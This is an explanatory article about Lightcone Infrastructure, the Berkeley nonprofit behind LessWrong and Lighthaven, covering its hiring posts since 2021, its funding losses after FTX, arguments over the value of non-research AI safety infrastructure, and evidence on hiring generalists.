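# Lightcone Infrastructure's hiring posts and non-research work in AI safety

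## Lightcone Infrastructure and its hiring posts since 2021

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that builds and runs shared facilities for people working on the risks of advanced AI. Its two largest projects are LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and Lighthaven, a former hotel of about 30,000 square feet that it rents out for conferences, fellowships and retreats. Oliver Habryka founded the team in 2017 and is its chief executive.

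Lightcone uses the word infrastructure for the websites, buildings, events and funding systems that these people rely on. Most of the jobs it offers are non-research roles. At an AI safety organisation, these roles support research or policy work without producing it, and include operations, software, design, events and grantmaking systems. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and Lightcone counts human extinction among the possible harms.

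Three hiring posts on LessWrong offered seven such roles between them.

| Date | Author | Roles | Team at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2021 | Oliver Habryka | Software engineer for LessWrong; generalist for the campus team; engineer and product manager for grantmaking software | A campus team and a site team under Habryka |
| 13 October 2023 | Raemon, a member of the team | Events and venue lead for Lighthaven | 7 core staff, 4 to 7 maintenance staff |
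| Between November 2025 and mid-March 2026 | Oliver Habryka | Senior designer; campus operations co-lead; core-team generalist | 7 core staff |

The first two dates come from *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021), an index of posts about the organisation on LessWrong, its own forum. Habryka wrote the last of the three posts after publishing a series of essays on how Lightcone works in November 2025.

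### From LessWrong to Lightcone

LessWrong grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. By 2017 the site was failing. It still had moderators and someone to run the servers and fix bugs, but nobody was doing much to develop the software, and the site missed much of the move to mobile phones. Habryka gives this account in the comments on his late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He set up the "LessWrong 2.0" team because he thought that the community around the forum could influence the long-term future and that the broken website was holding it back.

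The same team built the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for more technical writing on alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Before that, newcomers learned the subject largely by talking to a handful of researchers. The EA Forum adopted the team's code in 2019. That forum is the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In late 2024 Habryka estimated that activity on LessWrong was four to five times its 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. Many of his measures were highest in 2023, after ChatGPT launched.

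By 2021 the website was only part of the LessWrong team's work. *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* describes how Habryka had begun to ask what was holding back efforts to improve the long-term future, and running a good website no longer seemed enough. The team had built grantmaking software for Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on extinction risks, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives. The software had helped distribute more than $30 million. The team had also helped run dozens of online meetups during the pandemic and hundreds of in-person meetups, held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people, and opened an office. "LessWrong" had come to mean the organisation, the website and the group within the organisation that ran the website. After Habryka used the word three times in one sentence at a team meeting and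 his colleagues laughed, he decided to change the organisation's name.

The new name comes from physics, where an event's light cone is everything that a signal from it could ever reach. Habryka liked it as a symbol of how much of the universe humanity might one day fill. LessWrong kept its own team within the organisation, led by a colleague who goes by Ruby.

The 2021 post advertised three jobs, one for each kind of work Lightcone then did. One engineer would maintain and extend LessWrong. Another would take charge of the "S-Process", grantmaking software that gathers the judgments of many independent evaluators and helps funders divide money between projects. The third hire would be a generalist, chosen for broad ability and readiness to learn, who would join the campus team and build up an in-person community in the Bay Area. Habryka also invited pitches from people who fitted none of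 these jobs, including anyone who wanted to build a campus for 1,000 people. When a commenter asked for jobs in other cities, a team member replied that success in five to ten years would mean a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area and smaller hubs elsewhere.

### The offices and the hotel

The campus team's first project was the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley that opened in August 2021. The idea came partly from interviews with LessWrong users, who repeatedly said they lacked collaborators and good feedback, which new website features could do little to provide.

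The offices lasted about nineteen months. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace published the reasons for closing them in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* in March 2023. About 500 to 600 people, including guests, had used the space, and three organisations had their main office there: FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured. Lightcone was spending about $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors, plus staff time that Habryka and Pace valued at $75,000 a year.

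They gave other reasons more weight than cost. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space to know how well it worked, and Lightcone by then had two spaces. He also found an office hard to experiment with, since the host promises a basic service and then stays out of the way, and he was disappointed by how little most members had invested in one another. Habryka had a more fundamental objection. He had opened the offices on the assumption that the people around AI safety and effective altruism were roughly on track, so that "pouring gas into this existing engine" would do good. The 2021 advertisement for a campus generalist had rested on the same assumption. He began to doubt it in 2022, and his doubt grew much stronger that November when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed. He now thought growth was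 likely enough to be doing harm that he could not justify the effort. The offices closed on 24 March 2023.

Lightcone already had a second site, the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel. It had bought the hotel for $16.5 million before FTX fell, with a loan from Tallinn, and had at first planned to move the offices there. In an EA Forum thread, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, someone from Lightcone described the debt as "~$16MM-or-a-hotel", to be settled later. The renovation took a year and cost about $6 million, more than Lightcone had expected, with web developers from the core team managing the construction. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 282* that Lightcone was running low on money because of the building work and because it had received little grant money, and he asked wealthy readers to give six figures or more.

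The hotel, renamed Lighthaven, opened for bookings on 30 September 2023. Two weeks later Raemon advertised for an events and venue lead to run it. The lead would prepare and staff events, oversee repairs and building work in seven buildings, and manage a maintenance team of about four. The job was also partly commercial, because Lightcone wanted more paid events so that it would depend less on donors. It rented the campus cheaply to projects it favoured and at market rates to companies. A reader later commented that a Lightcone employee had said the organisation was no longer hiring for the role, although the application form was still open.

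### Lost funders and a pause in hiring

In *Lightcone is hiring! We build beautiful things for truth-seeking and world-saving*, posted in the winter of 2025–26, Habryka writes that Lightcone was actively hiring for the first time in almost two years. The pause would then have begun around the first half of 2024. The post does not explain the pause, but according to the late 2024 appeal, Lightcone had lost most of its income.

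Lightcone's main funders in 2022 were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future Fund closed when FTX collapsed. The FTX estate, which was recovering money for creditors, then sued Lightcone over the grants it had received, and Lightcone settled for $1.7 million. Habryka estimated that Lightcone gave back about half of what the Future Fund had paid it, that it spent another 15% on lawyers, and that the defence took most of his own energy in 2023. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation provided the money for the settlement, but $1.29 million of it was an advance. Until that was repaid, Lightcone would receive only half of what the fund's evaluators recommended for it.

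Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By late 2024, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka blames concern for Moskovitz's reputation and a rule against almost any work on building the "rationality community", the loose movement around LessWrong. He says most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI risk still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had handled some of the earlier grants, rated LessWrong's past effect as strongly positive. But he said Good Ventures had withdrawn before his team decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and he was not sure what they would have decided.

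Habryka estimated that these losses left about a sixth of the funding Lightcone had in 2022. Over 2023 it cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million that year, which helped keep it open. Lightcone had never hired quickly. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka puts the usual pace at about one core member a year. A shortage of money probably explains much of the longer gap. When he wrote that appeal, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and owed two interest payments of $1 million each on Lighthaven within the next twelve months.

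### Websites, a busier campus and the latest round

That appeal brought in a little over $2 million of the $3 million Lightcone needed, and grants in the middle of 2025 covered most of the rest. The core team stayed at seven but began building websites for other people's writing. In April 2025 it designed the site for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by the AI Futures Project of how AI might overtake human abilities. It then worked on the website and marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In October it built a site within a week for *Deciding to Win*, a report unrelated to AI on how the US Democratic Party should change. Habryka defended this project by arguing that the future depends heavily on how well the United States governs itself.

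Habryka reports several new inquiries a month for sites like *AI 2027* and thinks a lack of design work is holding LessWrong back, so Lightcone wants a senior designer. The designer would make websites and manage large projects from start to finish, working more closely with Habryka than many of the existing core staff do.

The campus operations co-lead would help run Lighthaven, which by then hosted festivals of more than 600 people and fellowships lasting months. Habryka writes that he and his colleagues had recently set prices for conferences, programmed the room-booking software, hired architects for city permits and plunged a toilet during an event there. The co-lead would also look for or invent new events. Lightcone urgently needed these because MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was about to move to its own space. MATS had booked the campus for five months of 2025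 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's revenue.

The third opening was for a generalist on the core team, the permanent group that does everything from programming and fundraising to managing construction. Candidates needed at least basic programming skill. In 2021, two of the three jobs had been for engineers who would each work on one piece of software. The later post had no such job, although LessWrong still took up much of the core team's time. Work on the grantmaking software had declined most. The software had by then helped to distribute more than $100 million, but Lightcone did less on it in 2025 than in earlier years, largely because it had no money to develop it.

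Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million of interest, so donations had to cover roughly $400,000. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects used another $1.7 million, and an interest payment that Lightcone had put off from 2024 added $1 million. In total, donors paid for about $3.1 million.

With no deferred payment ahead, Habryka asked on 13 December 2025 for $2 million to continue as before in 2026, and hoped for $3 million. He expected to shut Lightcone down and begin selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone had less than a month of spending in the bank. With $2 million, he expected to take on at least one more major project and hire one or two people to handle it, fewer than the three positions he advertised that winter.

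Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation platform every.org has shown $1,404,191 from 64 supporters, against a goal of $2 million. That is almost exactly the minimum Habryka had said Lightcone needed to survive. The whole drive probably raised more, since donors in Britain, Germany and Switzerland had other ways to give and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to add 12.5% to gifts up to a limit. Lightcone does not seem to have announced a final total or who got the three jobs.

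## The argument that infrastructure can matter as much as research

Habryka's case for infrastructure, spread over several years of posts and comments, rests on four premises:

1. People working on AI risk depend on places to publish, meet and get funding.
2. Such places are scarce or work badly.
3. A capable team can improve them enough to raise the output of many people at once.
4. The extra output makes a good future more likely.

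If all four are true, someone who builds infrastructure may do as much good as a researcher, even by improving each researcher's work only slightly. Suppose seven people run a forum that 700 researchers rely on. If they raise everyone's output by 1%, they add as much as seven average researchers would. Habryka makes a much stronger claim in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, where he wrote that he thought no organisation had reduced the risk of extinction from AI more cost-effectively than Lightcone over the previous five years, though he could not be very confident of it. He also expects most of LessWrong's benefit to come from a handful of decision-makers who learned something crucial there, a benefit that an average rise in output would not measure.

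A reader of *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* asked Habryka in 2021 what was needed besides a good website. He first named a campus where people could talk in person, then three capacities he thought important for surviving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The first was doing very good research and finding out what is true. The second was acting well in crises, since he expected something like ten more years "at least as crazy as 2020" before AGI. The third was negotiating when the stakes are high, because people who each hold part of a solution may have to strike deals before anyone uses it. Groups need these capacities more than individuals do, which is a reason to care about forums and campuses. However, Habryka's later estimates of Lightcone's value cover research, readership, grants and events,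 but not crisis response or negotiation.

### How much researchers depend on the forum

Habryka estimates that in 2017 newcomers needed more than 200 hours to learn AI alignment from public material, if they could learn it at all. He thinks 20 to 30 hours with the best posts were enough by 2020. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the AI Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied philosophy before he founded the AI Futures Project, found that an academic paper took him ten times as long to write as a post, and then took years to be published and get replies.

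Some of this writing would have appeared elsewhere. The commenter Czynski argued that LessWrong had drained discussion from independent blogs, which he thought were better places for it. Another commenter checked this against the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who also posts on LessWrong. In early 2017, before the relaunch, 21 of his posts drew 284 comments. In 2020, a series of 17 posts drew 259 comments on the blog and even more on LessWrong. This is only one blog, but LessWrong seems to have added to the discussion of its posts instead of moving it.

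There are also more good places to talk about AI than there used to be. Kokotajlo, who still supports Lightcone, expects LessWrong to matter less now that so many other people discuss AGI. Funding for infrastructure may be scarcer than the infrastructure itself. In December 2025, Habryka wrote that several new AI safety grant programmes could fund research but not the facilities researchers use.

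### The Open Philanthropy surveys

Open Philanthropy twice surveyed people whose work on AI safety and similar problems it considered promising. It asked which organisations, programmes and people had drawn them into the work or made them better at it. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. After the first survey, Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how much good it expected each respondent to do and estimated what each organisation had spent per point of impact.

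| Organisation | Main activity | Cost per impact point, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Summer programme for gifted teenagers | $9 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | Forum | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Forum | Conferences, groups and a forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Workshops on reasoning | $273 |

SPARC relies mostly on volunteers, and its figure leaves out the value of their time. The list is also incomplete, because Open Philanthropy chose organisations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Habryka removed one that had ranked below LessWrong after it asked to be removed.

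In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked respondents about a long list of named influences and then had them pick their top four. Yudkowsky's writing received about 45 mentions, the rest of LessWrong 40, and Lightcone's other work 15. Open Philanthropy's data had no cost estimates this time, so Habryka divided the mentions by rough budgets. The survey covered 2020 to early 2023, but his published ratios imply about 3.5 years of spending for Lightcone, 3.6 for university groups and 3.25 for the others. The last column uses 3.25 years for all.

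| Influence | Mentions | Yearly budget | Habryka's mentions per $1 million | Over 3.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| EA Global conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The correction raises Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from about 6% to 15%. The lead is still fragile, because it would disappear if Lightcone had actually spent a little over $2.6 million a year. Habryka called the division "an abuse of numbers". He concluded that Lightcone was competitive with the best options, but that the case for it being the very best was "kind of unstable".

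Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, found the method broadly sensible but rough. His main worry was that it could miss harm. Open Philanthropy invited people who were already doing promising work, so it was unlikely to hear from anyone whom LessWrong had put off the subject. It did ask about bad effects, but Rose doubted that the answers captured them well. The surveys also mostly compare LessWrong with other ways of recruiting and helping people. They are good evidence that the forum did this cheaply, but they do not show what the same money would have achieved if spent on research.

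### What event organisers would pay

Lighthaven has paying customers, which makes its value easier to estimate. In 2024 Lightcone set many of its prices by a formula. It asked organisers for the most they would pay before their next-best venue became just as attractive. It then estimated its marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of hosting that one event, and charged the midpoint between the two figures. On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the marginal cost. If the marginal cost is C:

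- The value to the organiser is 2C.
- The price is (C + 2C) / 2 = 1.5C.
- The value divided by the price is 2C / 1.5C, or about 1.33.

Each dollar of revenue therefore represents about $1.33 of value. At that rate, Lighthaven's 2025 revenue of about $3.2 million would represent $4.3 million of value, against costs of $3.6 million. Organisers would have gained about $1.1 million more than they paid, well over the gap between revenue and costs that donors covered.

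This assumes that Lightcone keeps only half of the surplus. It has since moved towards ordinary bargaining, and the more it keeps, the less value each dollar of revenue represents. But with the same two-to-one ratio, the venue would have been worth its 2025 costs unless Lightcone had kept more than about 78% of the surplus. Organisers also had a reason to understate what they would pay, since a higher answer meant a higher price. Habryka says many raised their estimates after their events.

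The calculation includes interest on the loan for the hotel but not the donations that helped pay for its renovation. It also counts a company's gain from a pleasant conference the same way as a safety group's. Above all, it treats an organiser's willingness to pay as a measure of good done. Habryka accepts this limit and offers the estimate to donors who already think the organisations that meet at Lighthaven are worth funding.

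### Dividing the credit for AI 2027

Credit is harder to divide when two teams work on the same project. Habryka reported that *AI 2027* had more than nine million views by December 2025 and that the US vice president had read it. He gave Lightcone, which designed the site, about 30% of the credit and the writers the rest. The AI Futures team put Lightcone's share closer to 15%.

The two teams could agree on every fact and still differ this much if they divide credit differently. Suppose that *AI 2027* would have had 70% of its effect as a plain document. Lightcone might then claim the 30% that the website added. By the same reasoning, the writers could claim 100%, because the site would have been useless without the text, and the shares would add up to 130%. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each side adds over every order in which they could join.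 Lightcone adds nothing if it joins first and 30% if it joins second, so its share is 15%. The teams may have reached their figures in some other way.

Habryka used his estimate of Lightcone's share in *AI 2027* to compare its work with that of 80,000 Hours, which has a budget of about $15 million a year and measures its success partly by the hours people spend on its material. 80,000 Hours counted 578,733 hours in its latest report. Readers had spent 745,423 hours on the *AI 2027* site in 2025 by the time Habryka wrote. If that attention was worth $15 million, a 30% share comes to $4.5 million and a 15% share to $2.25 million. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the $2 million in donations that Lightcone wanted for a normal year.

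Hours and page views are a poor measure of value. Habryka estimated that advertisements on the site would have earned about $20,000, while buying the same ten million page views through advertising would have cost about $20 million. Neither price depends on whether readers ended up with true beliefs. He guessed that the attention had done good but wrote that this was "certainly not obvious".

He estimates the highest leverage for the grantmaking software. He is fairly confident that it made more than $100 million in grants at least 20 to 30% more cost-effective, and his best guess is that it doubled their value. Even the low end would be worth $20 million or more, but he offers only a joke in support of it, that the margin was too small for his proof.

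### What the next dollar buys

Donors can only affect what Lightcone does next. Rose thought returns to extra spending on LessWrong might diminish 3 to 10 times more steeply than for many other grantees, since users write most of the content. He called those numbers "very made-up". But even a factor of 3, if correct, would reverse the 2020 ranking by raising LessWrong's cost per impact point from $46 to $138, above the $88 for 80,000 Hours.

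In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) argued that running LessWrong should not cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, even with new features, if its users helped. Habryka replied that it would cost at least $200,000 in someone's time, paid or unpaid, and at least $300,000 with a skeleton crew. At the time, LessWrong cost more than $1 million a year, so the benefits of active development have to justify most of its budget.

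Habryka answers that a site decays without developers, and he expects LessWrong would die slowly over three or four years if work on it slowed sharply. He thinks this happened to the old site, but that is only one case, and many of its writers had moved to their own blogs. In late 2024 he guessed that 15 to 20% of LessWrong's new users were already coming from chatbots, and he wanted a team ready to handle that shift. He also said that if LessWrong stopped being worth the effort, he would move the same people to something else. A donor is therefore funding the team's next project as much as the forum, and in 2025 that project was *AI 2027*.

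Michael Dickens, who publishes his reasons for his donations, thinks other work deserves the money first. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he listed Lightcone among the groups he would fund if he had more to give. He had already given it $100 that year, after one of its funding proposals persuaded him that much useful safety work probably depended on Lightcone. He explained his ranking with invented numbers. If Lightcone makes ten kinds of safety work 20% better, and each is worth one point, a donation to Lightcone is worth two points. That is more than a donation to the average safety organisation, but less than one to well-chosen policy work if such work is worth five points.

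On those numbers, Lightcone would have to improve everyone's work by 50% to be equally valuable. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) reported that his priorities had hardly changed. He also found, in a review of 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, that practical policy advocacy and communication were neglected. Lightcone's work on *AI 2027* belongs at least partly to that area, so his objection applies more to the forum than to the team's current work as a whole.

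### Whether the extra work does good

Kokotajlo and his wife gave Lightcone $10,000, but he was unsure whether its long-run effect would be good. He suggested that the most important factor might be whether powerful people take AI risk seriously when AGI is close, which could depend on who brings them the message. If they would listen to eminent professors but dismiss the idea because they associate it with "nerdy weirdos" from an internet forum, the world might have been better off without LessWrong. But the professors might equally have picked up their concerns from arguments that began on LessWrong. Since he could not settle this, he gave more weight to direct effects and to the character of the people involved, and he rated Lightcone highly on both.

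Habryka has similar doubts. He wrote in 2024 that the harm done by his wider community was probably of "comparable magnitude" to the good, and that he did not know which was larger. This is a serious problem for the argument from infrastructure, because raising everyone's output by 1% could then do more harm than good. Habryka also says LessWrong's ideas heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, including a co-founder of DeepMind who credits Yudkowsky for his work on AGI. This evidence of influence has the same weakness, because those companies are building the technology Habryka fears.

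Lightcone can avoid some of this by choosing whom it helps, and Samin objected to its choices. Lighthaven had hosted an event where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. Habryka had also told Samin that AI companies could hold recruiting events there, perhaps at a higher price. Samin said that friends of his regretted their donations when they heard this. Lightcone had said in *Hiring*, its 2023 advertisement for a venue lead, that it might rent to companies.

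Habryka replied that the surcharge might be very large, perhaps three or four times the usual cost of hosting an event. At a high enough price, he argued, a company would lose more than it gained. But a company would not knowingly accept such a price, so his argument holds only if the company overestimates what the event is worth. A better argument would be that the income would do more good than the recruiting did harm, though whether that is true depends on the event.

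Samin's other complaint was about trust. He had told Habryka about another group's plans and afterwards asked him not to use the information against that group. Habryka refused to promise this. He said the request went far beyond ordinary confidentiality, that Samin should have asked first, and that he had treated the information as sensitive anyway. He suspected Samin had written the post in retaliation. In a later version, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin added that he was now banned from Lighthaven and that his name was on a list sent to event organisers. Whoever was right, the more a field depends on one provider, the more people in it stand to lose by falling out with the person who runs it.

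### Non-research roles at other organisations

The same arithmetic makes a weaker case for most non-research jobs. A forum can help hundreds of people, but an operations manager at a research group of 20 helps only those 20. To add as much as another average researcher, the manager would have to raise the researchers' output by 5%. That seems plausible if they spend a day a week on visas and invoices, but much less so if the group already has good support staff. The gain also has to be compared with what the next-best applicant would have achieved.

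Employers want such staff. In November 2025, Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 406* listed openings at Constellation, a Berkeley office building that houses much of the Bay Area's AI safety work. Constellation was looking for a research programme manager, a "talent mobilization lead", an operations coordinator and two IT coordinators. In a comment on Lightcone's 2023 advertisement, someone from the grantmaker Longview asked Lightcone to refer good applicants it did not hire, because Longview was often looking for excellent events staff.

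These vacancies show demand for operations staff, but not that they are harder to find than researchers. Showing that would require knowing how long each kind of job stays open and how much better the person hired is than the runner-up. Employers may also create part of the shortage. Constellation's openings all required full-time work in Berkeley, as Lightcone's did in 2021. The commenter who asked Lightcone for jobs in other cities complained that Bay Area organisations were competing for the same few people while qualified candidates elsewhere had nowhere to apply.

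## Hiring generalists, the hiring bar and work trials

Lightcone uses "generalist" more broadly than some other employers. Constellation's job advertisement *Operations Generalist* uses the term for someone who runs a changing set of operations projects under a director of operations. Lightcone's generalists also do operations, but they move between that and unrelated tasks such as design, legal work, advertising and sales.

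Teams and their leaders change every few weeks. According to *Lightcone is hiring! We build beautiful things for truth-seeking and world-saving*, which Habryka posted on 17 January 2026, nearly everyone on the core team has managed everyone else at some point. Managing is therefore another task that generalists take in turn. Lightcone often gives two generalists a top priority and expects them to work out together what to do about it, whereas an assistant takes tasks off someone else's list.

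### The case for generalists

Habryka writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that he hires this way because "most cognitive skills are general in nature". He concludes that an organisation should look for the best generalists it can find, instead of the best person for a particular job, and then have them work on whatever problem matters most.

This assumes that people who are good at one kind of demanding work will be good at others, and that they can quickly learn what they don't know. Habryka is especially confident about the second assumption. He thinks most people overestimate how deep expertise goes, and that basic competence at a new task usually takes a few days. He estimates that he spent about 20 hours learning to renovate a kitchen. He says this let him do the work slowly and judge contractors much better, but doesn't claim it made him as fast or as good as a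 professional.

Whether a generalist is the better hire depends on how much the work varies and how much more a specialist would produce in their own field. Suppose a generalist produces one unit of work a month at any task, while a specialist produces 1.5 units in their own field and 0.5 outside it. If that field makes up a share p of the year's work, the specialist averages 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + p, units a month. The specialist is the better hire only if p is more than a half. But if the specialist produces three units a month in their own field, p only has to exceed a fifth. Habryka's view that expertise is shallow implies that the specialist's lead is usually small.

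The work at Lighthaven ranges from booking software to blocked toilets. Habryka and his colleagues had recently driven to a restaurant for extra food because a conference had ordered too little. They had also taken over from the cleaners and porters for a few days to find out which parts of the job were needlessly hard. A generalist has an advantage here, because the person who notices a problem may also be able to redesign the room or write the software that removes it. Other tasks are weaker evidence of this advantage, since fetching food takes no unusual ability and architects helped with the city permits.

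### The renovation and the one-week website

Habryka's main evidence for his thesis is the Lighthaven renovation, which the team behind LessWrong managed. He thinks the result is better than anything comparable he has seen, and visitors seem to agree. At conferences where Lightcone was able to add a question about the venue, the median rating was 10 out of 10 and the average was 9.4. The organizers of every annual conference held there wanted to return the next year.

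These ratings of the finished venue are weak evidence of how well Lightcone managed the building work. An experienced construction manager might have finished the renovation sooner or kept it closer to the expected cost. Lightcone also underestimated the campus's upkeep for 2024, forecasting $800,000 and spending $1.6 million, although revenue beat its forecast by the same amount.

The team also had experience with events. Habryka had run the first EA Global conference and led the team that turned it into an annual series with thousands of attendees. He says he designed Lighthaven around what he learned there. The renovation is good evidence that capable web developers can learn to manage builders, but some of the venue's quality probably came from years of specialist experience.

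The website for *Deciding to Win* shows the value of flexible staffing more than of transferable skill, since Lightcone's staff had already been designing websites for eight years. They were able to drop their other work and finish the site within a week, which took about three all-nighters. Habryka doubts that anyone else with the necessary skills was free at such short notice. The *Deciding to Win* team said they hired Lightcone only because they thought it was best placed to build an excellent website quickly.

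Lightcone's own advertisements also depart from the thesis. *Hiring*, its 2023 advertisement for a venue lead, required experience with event operations and the ability to use a drill and direct a large team during a hectic event, but not the ability to program. For the similar campus job in 2026, Habryka asked mainly for general problem-solving and the ability to learn, because the skills involved change from month to month. But for design work, he wanted a senior designer who could make beautiful websites, and would consider someone who had never touched code. Lightcone also has separate maintenance and cleaning staff.

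In practice, Lightcone seems to use generalists for work that keeps changing and specialists for work that recurs or needs a rare skill. This policy is sensible and fits the arithmetic above, but it gives generalists a smaller role than the claim that the best generalists are the key to building great things.

Gretta Duleba (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice in *How to Hire a Team*. She tells managers to hire only people whose skills bear directly on their plan. But she shares some of Habryka's preferences. She warns that narrow specialists coordinate badly because they don't understand the rest of the work, and she would try hiring one very capable generalist to manage contractors before building a team. The main difference is that she expects employers to have a plan before they hire, while Lightcone often doesn't know what its next project will be. In early 2024, for example, it could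 hardly have hired for *AI 2027* or for a report on the Democratic Party.

### What predicts good work

Psychologists have studied for decades how well hiring methods predict job performance. They usually measure this by correlating applicants' or employees' results on a test or interview with their supervisors' ratings of their work. A correlation of 0 means the method predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

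In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compare their 2022 estimates with those in an influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
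| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A work sample test has candidates do a piece of the job. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions. For cognitive tests, Sackett and colleagues give an updated correlation with job performance of 0.23, even lower than 0.31. Squaring this correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the tests account for. Murphy, in *Interpreting validity evidence*, recalls that for almost 25 years his field accepted that cognitive tests accounted for more than 25% of the variation. A correlation of 0.31 means they account for about 10%, and 0.23 means about 5%.

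Much of the change comes from how a statistical correction is applied. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its staff will have similar scores, which hides part of the link between scores and performance. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Earlier reviews took the size of this adjustment from studies where employers hired on the test, then applied it to studies of existing staff, most of whom had been hired in other ways. These studies made up about 80% of the total and needed little adjustment.

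Ones and Viswesvaran, and separately Oh, Mendoza and Le, rejected the revision, arguing that both kinds of study produce similar raw correlations. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, cite a 1984 review that separated the studies more finely. For cognitive tests, it found a raw correlation of 0.34 among existing staff, 0.30 when researchers tested applicants but employers ignored the scores, and 0.26 when employers used them. We would expect this pattern if hiring on a test hides part of its value. The size of the correction is still unsettled, but the old figure for cognitive tests was probably too high.

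Methods tied to a particular job predict performance better than measures of general ability, which seems to count against the generalist thesis. An employer who needs a designer should look at candidates' designs. But Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and job knowledge tests suit jobs poorly when people learn the skills after they start, as Lightcone's generalists repeatedly do. In their reply, they add that cognitive ability probably matters more for learning and training than for supervisors' overall ratings. Years of experience barely predict performance, which supports Habryka's lack of interest in long CVs.

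The research therefore doesn't rule out a team like Lightcone's, but it doesn't show that such a team is better than a team of specialists. It also suggests that a better way to test generalist candidates is to give them an unfamiliar task and see how quickly they learn it.

### The hiring bar

For the core team, Habryka tries to follow the startup investor Paul Graham's rule of hiring only people you could describe as an "animal". Graham means a person who "takes their work a little too seriously", such as a programmer who stays up until 4 a.m. to fix a bug or a designer who feels physical pain when something is two millimetres out of place.

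Habryka then lists what he thinks predicts a good fit:

- a strong affinity with the LessWrong Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning
- excitement about Edward Tufte's writing on design
- a career dedicated to reducing the risk of extinction from AI
- inspiration from Graham's essays on startups
- being very argumentative and having opinions of one's own

Only the requirement for basic programming skill clearly tests ability. The animal rule mostly tests drive, although people who care that much have often become very good at something. A taste for Tufte may be some evidence of an eye for design. The remaining items are about belief and temperament, and Habryka is open about this. He calls Lightcone "culturally thick" and thinks people who don't share much of its vision are unlikely to last on the core team.

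There are good reasons to want this. People who change teams every few weeks can't keep renegotiating their goals, and a shared vocabulary saves a lot of explaining. Lightcone also lets its staff make decisions that would need approval elsewhere, which is safer if they want the same things. In 2023 Lightcone was more flexible about the venue lead. A lead who knew the culture well might join broader strategy meetings, and one who didn't could concentrate on running the campus and deal mainly with Habryka.

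The drawback is a small and uniform pool of candidates. In *My thoughts on direct work and joining LessWrong*, Robert describes joining in 2022 as a software engineer. He had read LessWrong since about 2011, had interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was donating part of his income to it. He was probably an easy hire, but he was also very unlikely to bring in assumptions that were new to his colleagues.

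Hiring argumentative people is supposed to help with this, and probably does to some extent. Duleba advises against hiring people who want to argue about the fixed parts of an employer's vision, because the arguments never end. Habryka wants more argument than that, but among people who have read the same essays and chosen the same cause. They may argue hard about how to reduce AI risk and still miss a mistake they all share. This matters especially for Lightcone, since Habryka suspects that the wider community may have done as much harm as good. Still, insiders can change course, as he and Pace did when they closed the Lightcone Offices partly because of such doubts.

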